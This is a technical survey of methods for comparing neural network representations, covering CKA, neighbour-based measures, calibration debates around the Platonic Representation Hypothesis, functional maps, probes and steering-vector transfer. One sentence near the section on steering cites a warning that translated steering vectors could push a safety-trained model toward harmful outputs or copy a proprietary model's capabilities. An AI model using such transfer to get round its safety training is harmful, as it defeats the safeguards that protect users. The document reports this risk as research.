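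With the decoder trained to recognise individual images, retrieval between vision models also improved on bird photographs (from 0.14 with cosine similarity to 0.52) and on house numbers (from 0.07 to 0.31). For stitching, the decoder trained to classify often worked better. It raised average accuracy from 78% to 87% on CIFAR-100 and from 38% to 59% on house numbers, but lowered it from 55% to 50% on ImageNet.

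These tests used 500 anchors, or 1,000 on ImageNet. The decoders also had further training, which the cosine baseline lacked. The gains show that the decoders supply useful information, but they do not show how much of it a linear method could have extracted from the same training.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 similarity measures on six tests. Two check whether the scores track differences in the models' accuracy or outputs. Three check whether a measure distinguishes groups of models trained with different labels, misleading shortcut features or amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

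No measure did best everywhere. Over all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph neural networks. Jaccard similarity, which compares lists of nearest neighbours, did best on vision models, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graph neural networks. CCA-based measures and the two topological measures, RTD and IMD, generally did worse than the neighbour-based measures and CKA.

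A measure's success on one network is poor evidence of how well it will do on another. In a ResNet18 image classifier, the correlation between layers' similarity and their closeness was 0.97 for RTD, 0.87 for CKA, 0.55 for Jaccard similarity and zero for IMD. In BERT, a language model, the correlation was 0.39 for RTD and 0.96 for both CKA and Jaccard similarity.

ReSi does not include functional maps. Its closest measure is the eigenspace overlap score, which has the same form as subspace overlap but uses the spans of the raw neurons. On one graph neural network, it ordered the layers perfectly but did not reliably identify which models had learned a shortcut (0.43, against 1.00 for CKA and RTD). Applying the same formula to spectral bases in these tests would show directly what the graphs add.

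### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The disagreement between kinds of measure is central to a debate about whether all capable models are converging on the same representation of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they are, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours in language models and image models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The more capable the language model, the more its neighbour lists overlapped with those of the image models.

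They also had a theoretical argument, which the essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains. Some training methods pull together the representations of inputs that tend to occur together. Under ideal conditions, the dot product of two representations then approximates, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the inputs occur together than they would by chance. If images and captions record the same events without losing information, these frequencies are the same for both. An image model and a language model should then have the same table of dot products. Linear CKA compares these tables, so this kind of convergence should show up in CKA.

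Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons to distrust the raw scores. One is that, with a limited number of inputs, even unrelated representations have a positive CKA, which rises with the number of neurons. For two unrelated layers of d independent neurons with equal variance, CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 neurons and 0.80 for 4,096. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the effect, but wider models still have a higher baseline. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance level of 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width.

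The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is larger even if no layers correspond.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairing of the inputs many times, using the same shuffle for all layers, and recording the highest score each time. If c is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

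$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which is sensitive to the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

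*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the shortest network of edges connecting all the inputs, and counts the edges the two trees share. This measure was above chance for all 204 pairs, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours.

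The new measure is less global than it looks. When no distances are tied, the tree always contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such an edge, so at least n/2 of the tree's n − 1 edges, more than half, are nearest-neighbour links. Part of the high correlation therefore follows from how the measure is defined.

The evidence on distances is more convincing. You and colleagues multiplied each shared neighbour or edge by a weight,

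$$w=\exp\!\left(-\,|\log d_X-\log d_Y|\,/\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two spaces after rescaling, and a smaller ε demands closer agreement. The local score kept 86% of its value at ε = 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01, and the global score fell almost in step. A fall of this kind is inevitable, since at ε = 0.01 even a 1% mismatch in every distance would reduce the score to 37%. But the link between alignment and model size also weakened as ε shrank, which the formula does not force. The same happened for videos and their captions, and with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data.

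### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether the agreement on neighbours is local. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the sample, so two models can agree on the neighbours of a car picture simply because the sample contains only a few pictures of cars. They kept the number of neighbours at ten but enlarged the collection the neighbours were drawn from. Agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with a million or more items, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

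When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1% of the collection, agreement between image and language models remained stable as the collection grew. Stronger language models tended to agree better with vision models at 1%, but not when the comparison used ten neighbours among a million items. Recent language models also fell short of the original trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and their agreement with the image model levelled off.

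Further tests on ImageNet photographs with long captions showed where the disagreement lay. CKA between image and language models was 83 to 92% of its value between different vision models. For a stricter measure, the rank correlation between all pairwise distances, the figure was only 51 to 58%. This correlation was highest (0.75) when Koepke and colleagues kept just the three strongest directions of each representation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The remaining directions were similar across models of the same modality, so they were not just noise. Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100–250 words.

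Koepke and colleagues suggest that local agreement, which survives calibration, and global agreement, which does not, both reflect the same coarse overlap. This doesn't explain why calibration weakens the trend only for global agreement. The distinction that You and colleagues draw between relations and distances fits that result better. The two explanations are compatible if models share broad groupings but not exact distances or fine detail.

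A nearest-neighbour graph discards most information about distance, so functional maps belong with the measures whose trend remained after calibration. However, the graphs that Fumero et al. and Sarkar used have even larger neighbourhoods than the 1% at which agreement stays stable, and truncation removes further detail. At such settings, overlap could be high even if the two spaces had completely different fine structure, as in the example of the ten tight classes.

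They also qualify Maiorca's broader claim that angular relationships and spectral structure are among the properties that converge across independently trained models. Koepke and colleagues found strong agreement between models of the same kind of data, which is consistent with this claim. But agreement between images and text is much weaker beyond broad categories.

### Controls for a claim of shared non-linear structure

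Shuffling the pairs gives the chance level of any score. If the researcher picks the best of several layers, graph settings or values of k, each shuffle must repeat the whole search. Shuffling only within classes is a stricter control, because it preserves the class structure and destroys the rest. For the ten tight classes, the observed overlap of 0.21 is well above the value of about 0.04 from a full shuffle, but shuffling within classes also gives about 0.21, which shows that the layers share nothing beyond the classes.

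This control matters even more for individual singular values than for their average. For two unrelated sets of 50 mean-zero functions on 1,000 inputs, the average squared singular value is only 0.05, but the largest singular value is about 0.44. The largest value is this high because the singular value decomposition finds the combinations of functions that match best, and some match well by chance.

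Testing on held-out inputs can reveal such chance matches. One can find the best-matching functions on half of the inputs, extend them to the other half by averaging their values over each new input's nearest neighbours, and check whether they still correlate. If the map was estimated from anchors, the test must exclude them.

A linear baseline should have the same information as the functional map, including any unpaired inputs, labels or extra training. For subspace overlap with all pairs known, a natural choice is mean squared CCA between the k strongest principal components of each layer. It uses the same inputs and the same number of functions, so it has the same chance level when all the functions have mean zero. If the spectral bases do not score clearly higher, the graphs have revealed no additional agreement. The comparison should also include mutual nearest neighbours, to show whether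 the eigenvectors add anything to the neighbour lists.

Finally, the result should hold for different numbers of neighbours, for both Euclidean and cosine distance, and for several values of k chosen at gaps between eigenvalues. Adding inputs while keeping the number of neighbours fixed would test whether the agreement extends to finer detail. Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed would give a realistic upper limit for the overlap, since even they may not reach 1.

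## Uses in interpretability

Interpretability researchers often compare layers of one network, or several networks given the same inputs. A concept f, such as a label for sentences in the past tense, is then the same list of numbers at every layer, so transferring it doesn't require a functional map.

What changes between layers is how well the arrangement of the activations fits the concept. One way to measure this is the share of f that a layer's slow functions can represent:

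$$\mathrm{share}_Y(f)=\frac{\|\Phi_Y^{\top}f\|^2}{\|f\|^2}.$$

Before computing the share, one should subtract the mean from f and leave the constant function out of the basis. Otherwise, a label true of 90% of the inputs would get a share of 0.9 from the constant function alone. The share runs from 0 to 1. For shuffled labels, its expected value is k/(n − 1), the same chance level as for subspace overlap.

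### Following a concept through the layers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same inputs through the network and record one activation vector per input at every layer, for example at the last token of each sentence.
2. Build a graph for each layer with the same settings, and compute its k slowest non-constant functions.
3. Compute the concept's share at each layer for several values of k, and compare it with the share for shuffled labels.
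4. Compute the concept's sum of squared differences on each graph, and divide it by the average for shuffled labels. This relative roughness does not depend on k.

This example uses eight sentences, one for each combination of tense (past or present), number (singular or plural subject) and topic (animals or vehicles). Each layer has three neurons, one per property, and a neuron's gap is the difference between its two output values. A graph joins each sentence to its three nearest neighbours, with weight exp(−gap²). With the gaps in the table, each neighbour differs from the sentence in exactly one property. The eigenvectors of D − W are then the three properties, coded as +1 and −1, their products, and the constant function.

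| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for tense | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gap for number | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gap for topic | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of tense (k = 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative roughness of tense | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Share of "past tense and about animals" (k = 2) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for tense | 100% | 100% | 100% |

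Tense becomes steadily smoother from the early layer to the late one, but with k = 2 its share jumps from 0 to 1, because tense moves from third to second place among the slow functions. With k = 3, the share would be 1 in all three layers. A sudden rise in the share at one layer may therefore reflect only the choice of k, and the relative roughness helps to check this.

The combined concept, "past tense and about animals", is made up of equal parts tense, topic and their product. In the early layer, the two slowest functions are topic and number, so they capture only the topic part. In the later layers, the two slowest functions capture both tense and topic but miss the product.

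### Comparison with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. In the example, a probe for tense predicts perfectly at every layer because tense can be read from the tense neuron alone, however small that neuron's gap. The probe shows that the information is present, while the share shows whether tense is one of the main ways the layer groups its inputs.

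A linear probe fitted by least squares to centred data explains a fraction ‖Q_Xᵀf‖²/‖f‖² of f's variance on the fitting data, where Q_X is the orthonormal basis of the neurons' span that CCA uses. The share has the same form, so it is the fit of a linear probe fitted to the slow functions instead of the neurons. With 768 independent neurons and 1,000 inputs, an ordinary probe explains about 77% of the variance of random labels, so researchers have to test it on new inputs. A probe fitted to fifty slow functions explains only about 5%.

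The share can also be high when a linear probe fails. Suppose a layer places its inputs in four tight clusters at the corners of a square, one for each combination of tense and topic. The concept "past tense or about animals, but not both" is true at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those corners from the other two, so a linear classifier reaches at most 75% accuracy if the clusters are the same size. If no edges join the clusters, the three slowest non-constant functions represent the concept exactly.

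Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, make the same distinction between information that is available and information that organises the space. They note that a probe can succeed merely because the concept correlates with another variable that the model uses. They instead describe each sentence by a set of linguistic features and learn which differences in features best predict the distances between activations. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffle its values and compute how much the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances drops.

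Jalouzot and colleagues applied this method to 43 language models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters, using 7,700 artificial sentences and 12 features. The predicted distances correlated with the actual distances at about 0.2 in the shallowest and deepest layers and at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers. In many models, the main syntactic features were also most important in the middle layers. When they compared whole models by the importance of each feature at each layer, release date and model family explained the similarities better than size did.

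Their method has an advantage over the share because it analyzes all the features together, on sentences designed to keep the features nearly uncorrelated. If past-tense sentences in a sample also tend to be longer, tense could have a high share only because the layer groups sentences by length. One remedy is to regress f on length and compute the share of the residual.

### Finding where two layers differ

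When the pairing between X and Y is known, C = Φ_YᵀΦ_X shows which distinctions are present in one layer but not the other. The squared length of column j is the share of X's j-th slow function that Y's basis captures. Individual eigenvectors can mix, so the singular vectors of C are more reliable than its columns. Fumero and colleagues used the largest singular component to locate the shifted class, but with a known pairing, the smallest ones identify functions that are slow on X but that Y's basis can barely represent.

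It is also possible to ask which inputs are involved. For input i, the mismatch is

$$m_i=\|\Phi_X(i,:)-\Phi_Y(i,:)\,C\|^2,$$

the squared difference between its coordinates in X's basis and the best reconstruction of those coordinates from Y's basis. The mismatches over all inputs add up to k(1 − overlap), so they divide the total disagreement among the inputs. Rotating the eigenvectors within either basis does not change them.

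Suppose one layer sorts twelve photographs into groups of four dogs, four cats and four trucks. A second layer also separates the trucks, but sorts the animals into indoor and outdoor scenes, with two dogs and two cats in each. With three functions per layer, including the constant, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0. The function with singular value 0 is positive on dogs, negative on cats and zero on trucks. The mismatch is 0 for every truck and 1/8 for every animal. Reversing the comparison gives the indoor–outdoor distinction, which the first layer lacks.

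The mismatch is less useful when a difference affects all inputs equally. In the sentence example, tense replaces grammatical number as one of the two slowest functions between the early and late layers. Every sentence has a mismatch of 1/8, so the change shows only in the singular functions.

### From a function back to a direction

Researchers often test a concept by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a layer's activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. A functional map produces a function with one number per input, so it doesn't supply a steering vector, which needs one number per neuron.

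If the pairing is known, the activations provide the missing step. Let Y hold the target layer's centred activations and g the concept's centred values on the same inputs. Then

$$v=Y^{\top}g$$

is a vector in activation space. For a yes-or-no label, v is proportional to the mean activation of the "yes" inputs minus that of the "no" inputs, which is a common recipe for a steering vector. Replacing g with its slow part, Φ_YΦ_Yᵀg, gives less weight to inputs whose label differs from their neighbours'. Neither version needs C, because the labels are already known.

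For stitching, Fumero and colleagues fitted an orthogonal map to their estimated matches between the two spaces. If the pairing is unknown, the same map could also carry a steering vector from one space to the other. The graph may help to find the matches even when the relation between the spaces is nonlinear, but the map is linear and cannot reproduce that relation.

There may be no single direction that produces a given change. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, for example, the step from January to February is opposite to the step from July to August, so no fixed vector moves every month forward by one. Rotating the plane of the circle does, and a functional map would represent that rotation as a shift, but an experimenter would still have to find the plane in the neurons' activation space.

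None of these measurements shows that the network uses a concept. To show that, one has to change the concept's representation and see whether the output changes. In the sentence example, suppose the layer after the late one gives the tense neuron zero weight. Tense still has a share of 1 in the late layer, and a probe can still decode it, but changing it has no effect on the output.

### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

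Most work on transferring features between language models uses linear maps. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* explains why probes and steering vectors need different ones. The 2026 paper fits one affine map from model A's activations to model B's and another from B's to A's, without using texts about the concept. Let M_{A→B} and M_{B→A} be the matrices of these maps. A steering vector v is a displacement of an activation, so the forward matrix carries it. A probe w turns an activation into a score, so using it on B means first mapping B's activations back to A:

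$$v_B=M_{A\to B}\,v_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A.$$

The formulas for steering vectors and probes give the same vector when the map is orthogonal, but the results can differ greatly with other maps. If B equals A except that its second neuron's output is ten times larger, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) for steering and (1, 0.1) for probing, which are 79° apart. A functional map transports functions, so it corresponds to the formula for probes. Using its output for steering requires the extra step through the activations.

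Linear maps can transfer some probes and steering vectors between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applied probes trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to activations from the 160-million-parameter version, after using a linear map to convert those activations to the smaller model's space. The probes' average accuracy over eight datasets was similar to that of probes trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response also transferred between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active on few inputs, did not transfer without further training.

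A rotation, which is an even more restricted map, may be enough for individual words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a vector that steers a model towards producing it, and fits an orthogonal map between two models' vectors on one set of concepts. It then uses this map to transfer the vectors of held-out concepts that share no word stems with the first set, and steers the receiving model with them. The controls include random directions and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Where that is true, a functional map could at most help find the rotation from few pairs, as it did for word embeddings.

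Researchers can also use shared anchor inputs to transfer a behaviour between models. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), the direction for a behaviour is the mean activation of positive examples minus that of negative ones. The method expresses this direction in coordinates based on the anchors, averages it over several source models, and reconstructs it in a new model from that model's activations on the anchors. The new model needs no examples of the behaviour. The method resembles relative representations more than functional maps, since it builds no graph.

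Part of a steering vector may have no counterpart in another model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions for four animal traits and six emotion traits, and steered each model with its own direction while it scored texts written under the influence of the same trait. Steering improved the model's predictions most reliably when the same model had written the text. The paper attributes this to model-specific components of the directions. It did not try to map the directions between models, so a good map might still transfer the shared part.

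Transferring steering vectors also carries risks. Maiorca warns that translating or steering representations could push a safety-trained model towards harmful outputs, or copy capabilities from a proprietary model without its owner's consent.

### Matching sparse features

A sparse-autoencoder feature assigns a strength to every input, so it is already a function on the representation space. If two models have processed the same inputs, researchers can match their features by correlating these strengths, without a graph or functional map. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by training one set of features for several layers or models. Each feature has a single strength per input but a separate vector in every layer or model. Those vectors are in activation coordinates, so researchers can use them for steering.

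Slow functions are poorly suited to very sparse features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 3,000 inputs and the graph joins each input to its 300 nearest neighbours. Each of the ten has at least 300 edges, and at most nine lead to the others, so at least 97% lead outside the group. With equal edge weights, this makes the feature almost as rough as random noise. A basis of 50 slow functions would usually miss it, even if all ten inputs were very close together. A smaller neighbourhood would help if the sample contained enough examples of the feature.

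Matching features one at a time can miss how they are arranged. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because the concepts are related. In its example of five features in three dimensions, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Listing the five vectors separately does not make this grouping explicit.

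To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues place the feature vectors W_i in the columns of a matrix W and compute the eigenspaces of F = WWᵀ. The share of feature i in eigenspace e is

$$p_{i,e}=\frac{\|P_eW_i\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2},$$

where P_e projects onto that eigenspace. In the example, F has eigenvalue 1.5 on the plane and 2 on the axis, so "rock" lies entirely in one eigenspace and "heads" entirely in the other. Reordering the features leaves F unchanged. The formula resembles the share of a concept in a spectral basis, but F compares directions in activation space, whereas the graph Laplacian compares inputs. Its eigenspaces are therefore already expressed in neurons. They describe how features are stored, but do not show which inputs a layer places near each other.

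### Model Alignment Search

To test whether two networks use their representations in the same way, Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges part of their activations and checks the resulting behaviour. The method (MAS) learns a rotation, combined with a scale factor, for each network. The rotation should put the information that affects behaviour into the first d coordinates and everything else into the remaining ones. For two networks of equal width, an intervention replaces network B's activation h_B with

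$$h_B'=Q_B^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\right],$$

where D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the others to zero. B's relevant coordinates now come from A, but B keeps the rest of its own activation. B then continues its computation from h_B′. If the alignment is right, its output should match what the transferred information implies.

The training includes exchanges in both directions and between two activations of the same network. The score is the accuracy of the outputs on held-out exchanges, and Grant reports it for the worst direction. Functional maps and the linear similarity measures have no equivalent test, because they never run the network on altered activations.

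Most of the experiments use small networks that learned to count. Each network reads 1 to 20 symbols, then a signal, and must output the same number of response symbols. For recurrent networks with 128 units, the exchange worked with as few as four coordinates. Ordinary stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank two. Grant explains that stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one suitable activation for each outcome. It can also draw on information that the source network ignores. Good stitching is therefore weaker evidence than a successful exchange that two networks work in the same way.

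MAS disagreed most clearly with other similarity measures when comparing recurrent networks with transformers on the counting task. The recurrent network stores the count in its hidden state and updates it. The transformers recompute the count at every step, so exchanging one hidden state does not transfer the count. MAS gave a low score, while linear CKA and a related comparison of distance tables gave scores that Grant considers too high. Subspace overlap could also overstate the similarity, because both networks' activations can group inputs by count even if only one network later uses the count from them.

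Grant also found that recurrent networks represented numbers differently depending on whether they had learned to copy the count, round it or take its remainder after division by four. A larger experiment used the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned to be either toxic or non-toxic, with three random seeds for each. Toxic models aligned better with one another than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models did not align significantly better with one another than with toxic ones, so the score is not yet a symmetrical test for toxicity.

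Grant notes that MAS does not guarantee that the exchanged coordinates are free of irrelevant activity. MAS also uses linear rotations, so if the relevant information lies on a curve, it can exchange the subspace that contains the curve but does not identify positions along it. A study could combine the two approaches by using a graph to find a distinction that two layers share, estimating the corresponding subspace in each layer, and exchanging it to test whether behaviour changes accordingly.

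### Curved structure in language models

No published study appears to have computed a functional map between the hidden layers of language models. Sarkar came closest, but used the final embeddings of two sentence encoders and did not compare their layers. Maiorca notes that the computation needed for Laplacian eigenvectors is an obstacle for detailed graphs and very large models, and that the method needs the whole sample, which makes it awkward for data that arrive continuously. For a few thousand inputs, though, the amount of computation is a weak explanation for the lack of studies. Fumero and colleagues needed two minutes or less for 3,000 inputs. At that rate, comparing every adjacent pair of layers in a 40-layer model would take under an hour and a half, not counting the time to run the model.

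There is evidence that language models contain the kind of curved structure for which functional maps were designed. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested which shapes best describe dates, times of day, durations and other temporal concepts. For each candidate shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters, they specify the ideal distance d_ij between every pair of labels. They then fit a linear projection W of the activations into three dimensions and measure its error, called stress, on held-out inputs:

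$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

The main tests used versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with two to three billion parameters, and further tests used Llama models with up to 70 billion. Calendar dates fitted a circle best, with December next to January, but when the prompt asked about seasons, the same dates fitted separate clusters best. Stress values for different shapes are often close, so Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on different splits of the data and tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

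Adding noise to the subspace that contained the shape consistently made the models worse at the task, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the models use these subspaces, but it is weaker evidence that they use the exact shape, since the noise also destroys other information there.

Linear comparisons can work on curved shapes. A circle of dates lies in a plane, so if two models both contain one, a linear map can align the planes. Linear measures may also capture most of the change from a circle to clusters. Suppose one layer spaces the twelve months evenly around a circle, while another places them in four tight seasonal clusters, with every pair of clusters the same distance apart. Mean squared CCA is 0.83 and linear CKA is 0.68. If the second layer's graph has no edges between seasons, its slow functions represent 83% of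 the circle's two slowest functions, which equals the CCA score. Functional maps would add more if one layer bent or rolled up a shape that another layer left flat.

Graph-like structure can also arise within a single prompt. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can learn a graph from a long random walk on it, written as a sequence of words in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After enough context, the words' representations reflect the graph, even though the prompt contains no description of it. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) explains this by showing that a simplified transformer is biased towards functions that vary slowly along the graph.

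In one model, attention replaces each word's representation with a weighted average over related words, such as its neighbours. Repeated averaging weakens rough patterns faster than smooth ones. On the circle of months, for example, averaging each month with its two neighbours multiplies the amplitude of a pattern with one full wave by 0.91, one with two waves by 0.67 and one with three by 0.33. After five such layers, 63% of the first pattern's amplitude remains, 13% of the second's and 0.4% of the third's.

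Yang and colleagues assume the attention pattern rather than deriving it from training, and report that their assumptions explain over 70% of the attention connections in real models. Their theory also predicts that models should be robust to rough noise in the prompt, and their experiments confirmed this.

These random-walk prompts would make a good test for functional maps, because the true graph is known. A researcher could compute the slow functions of that graph and measure how well the slow functions of the activations match them at each layer. The test should include ordinary CCA as a baseline. If averaging has left mainly slow functions in the hidden states, the neurons are already combinations of those functions, and a linear comparison with the true graph's eigenvectors would find them without a nearest-neighbour graph.
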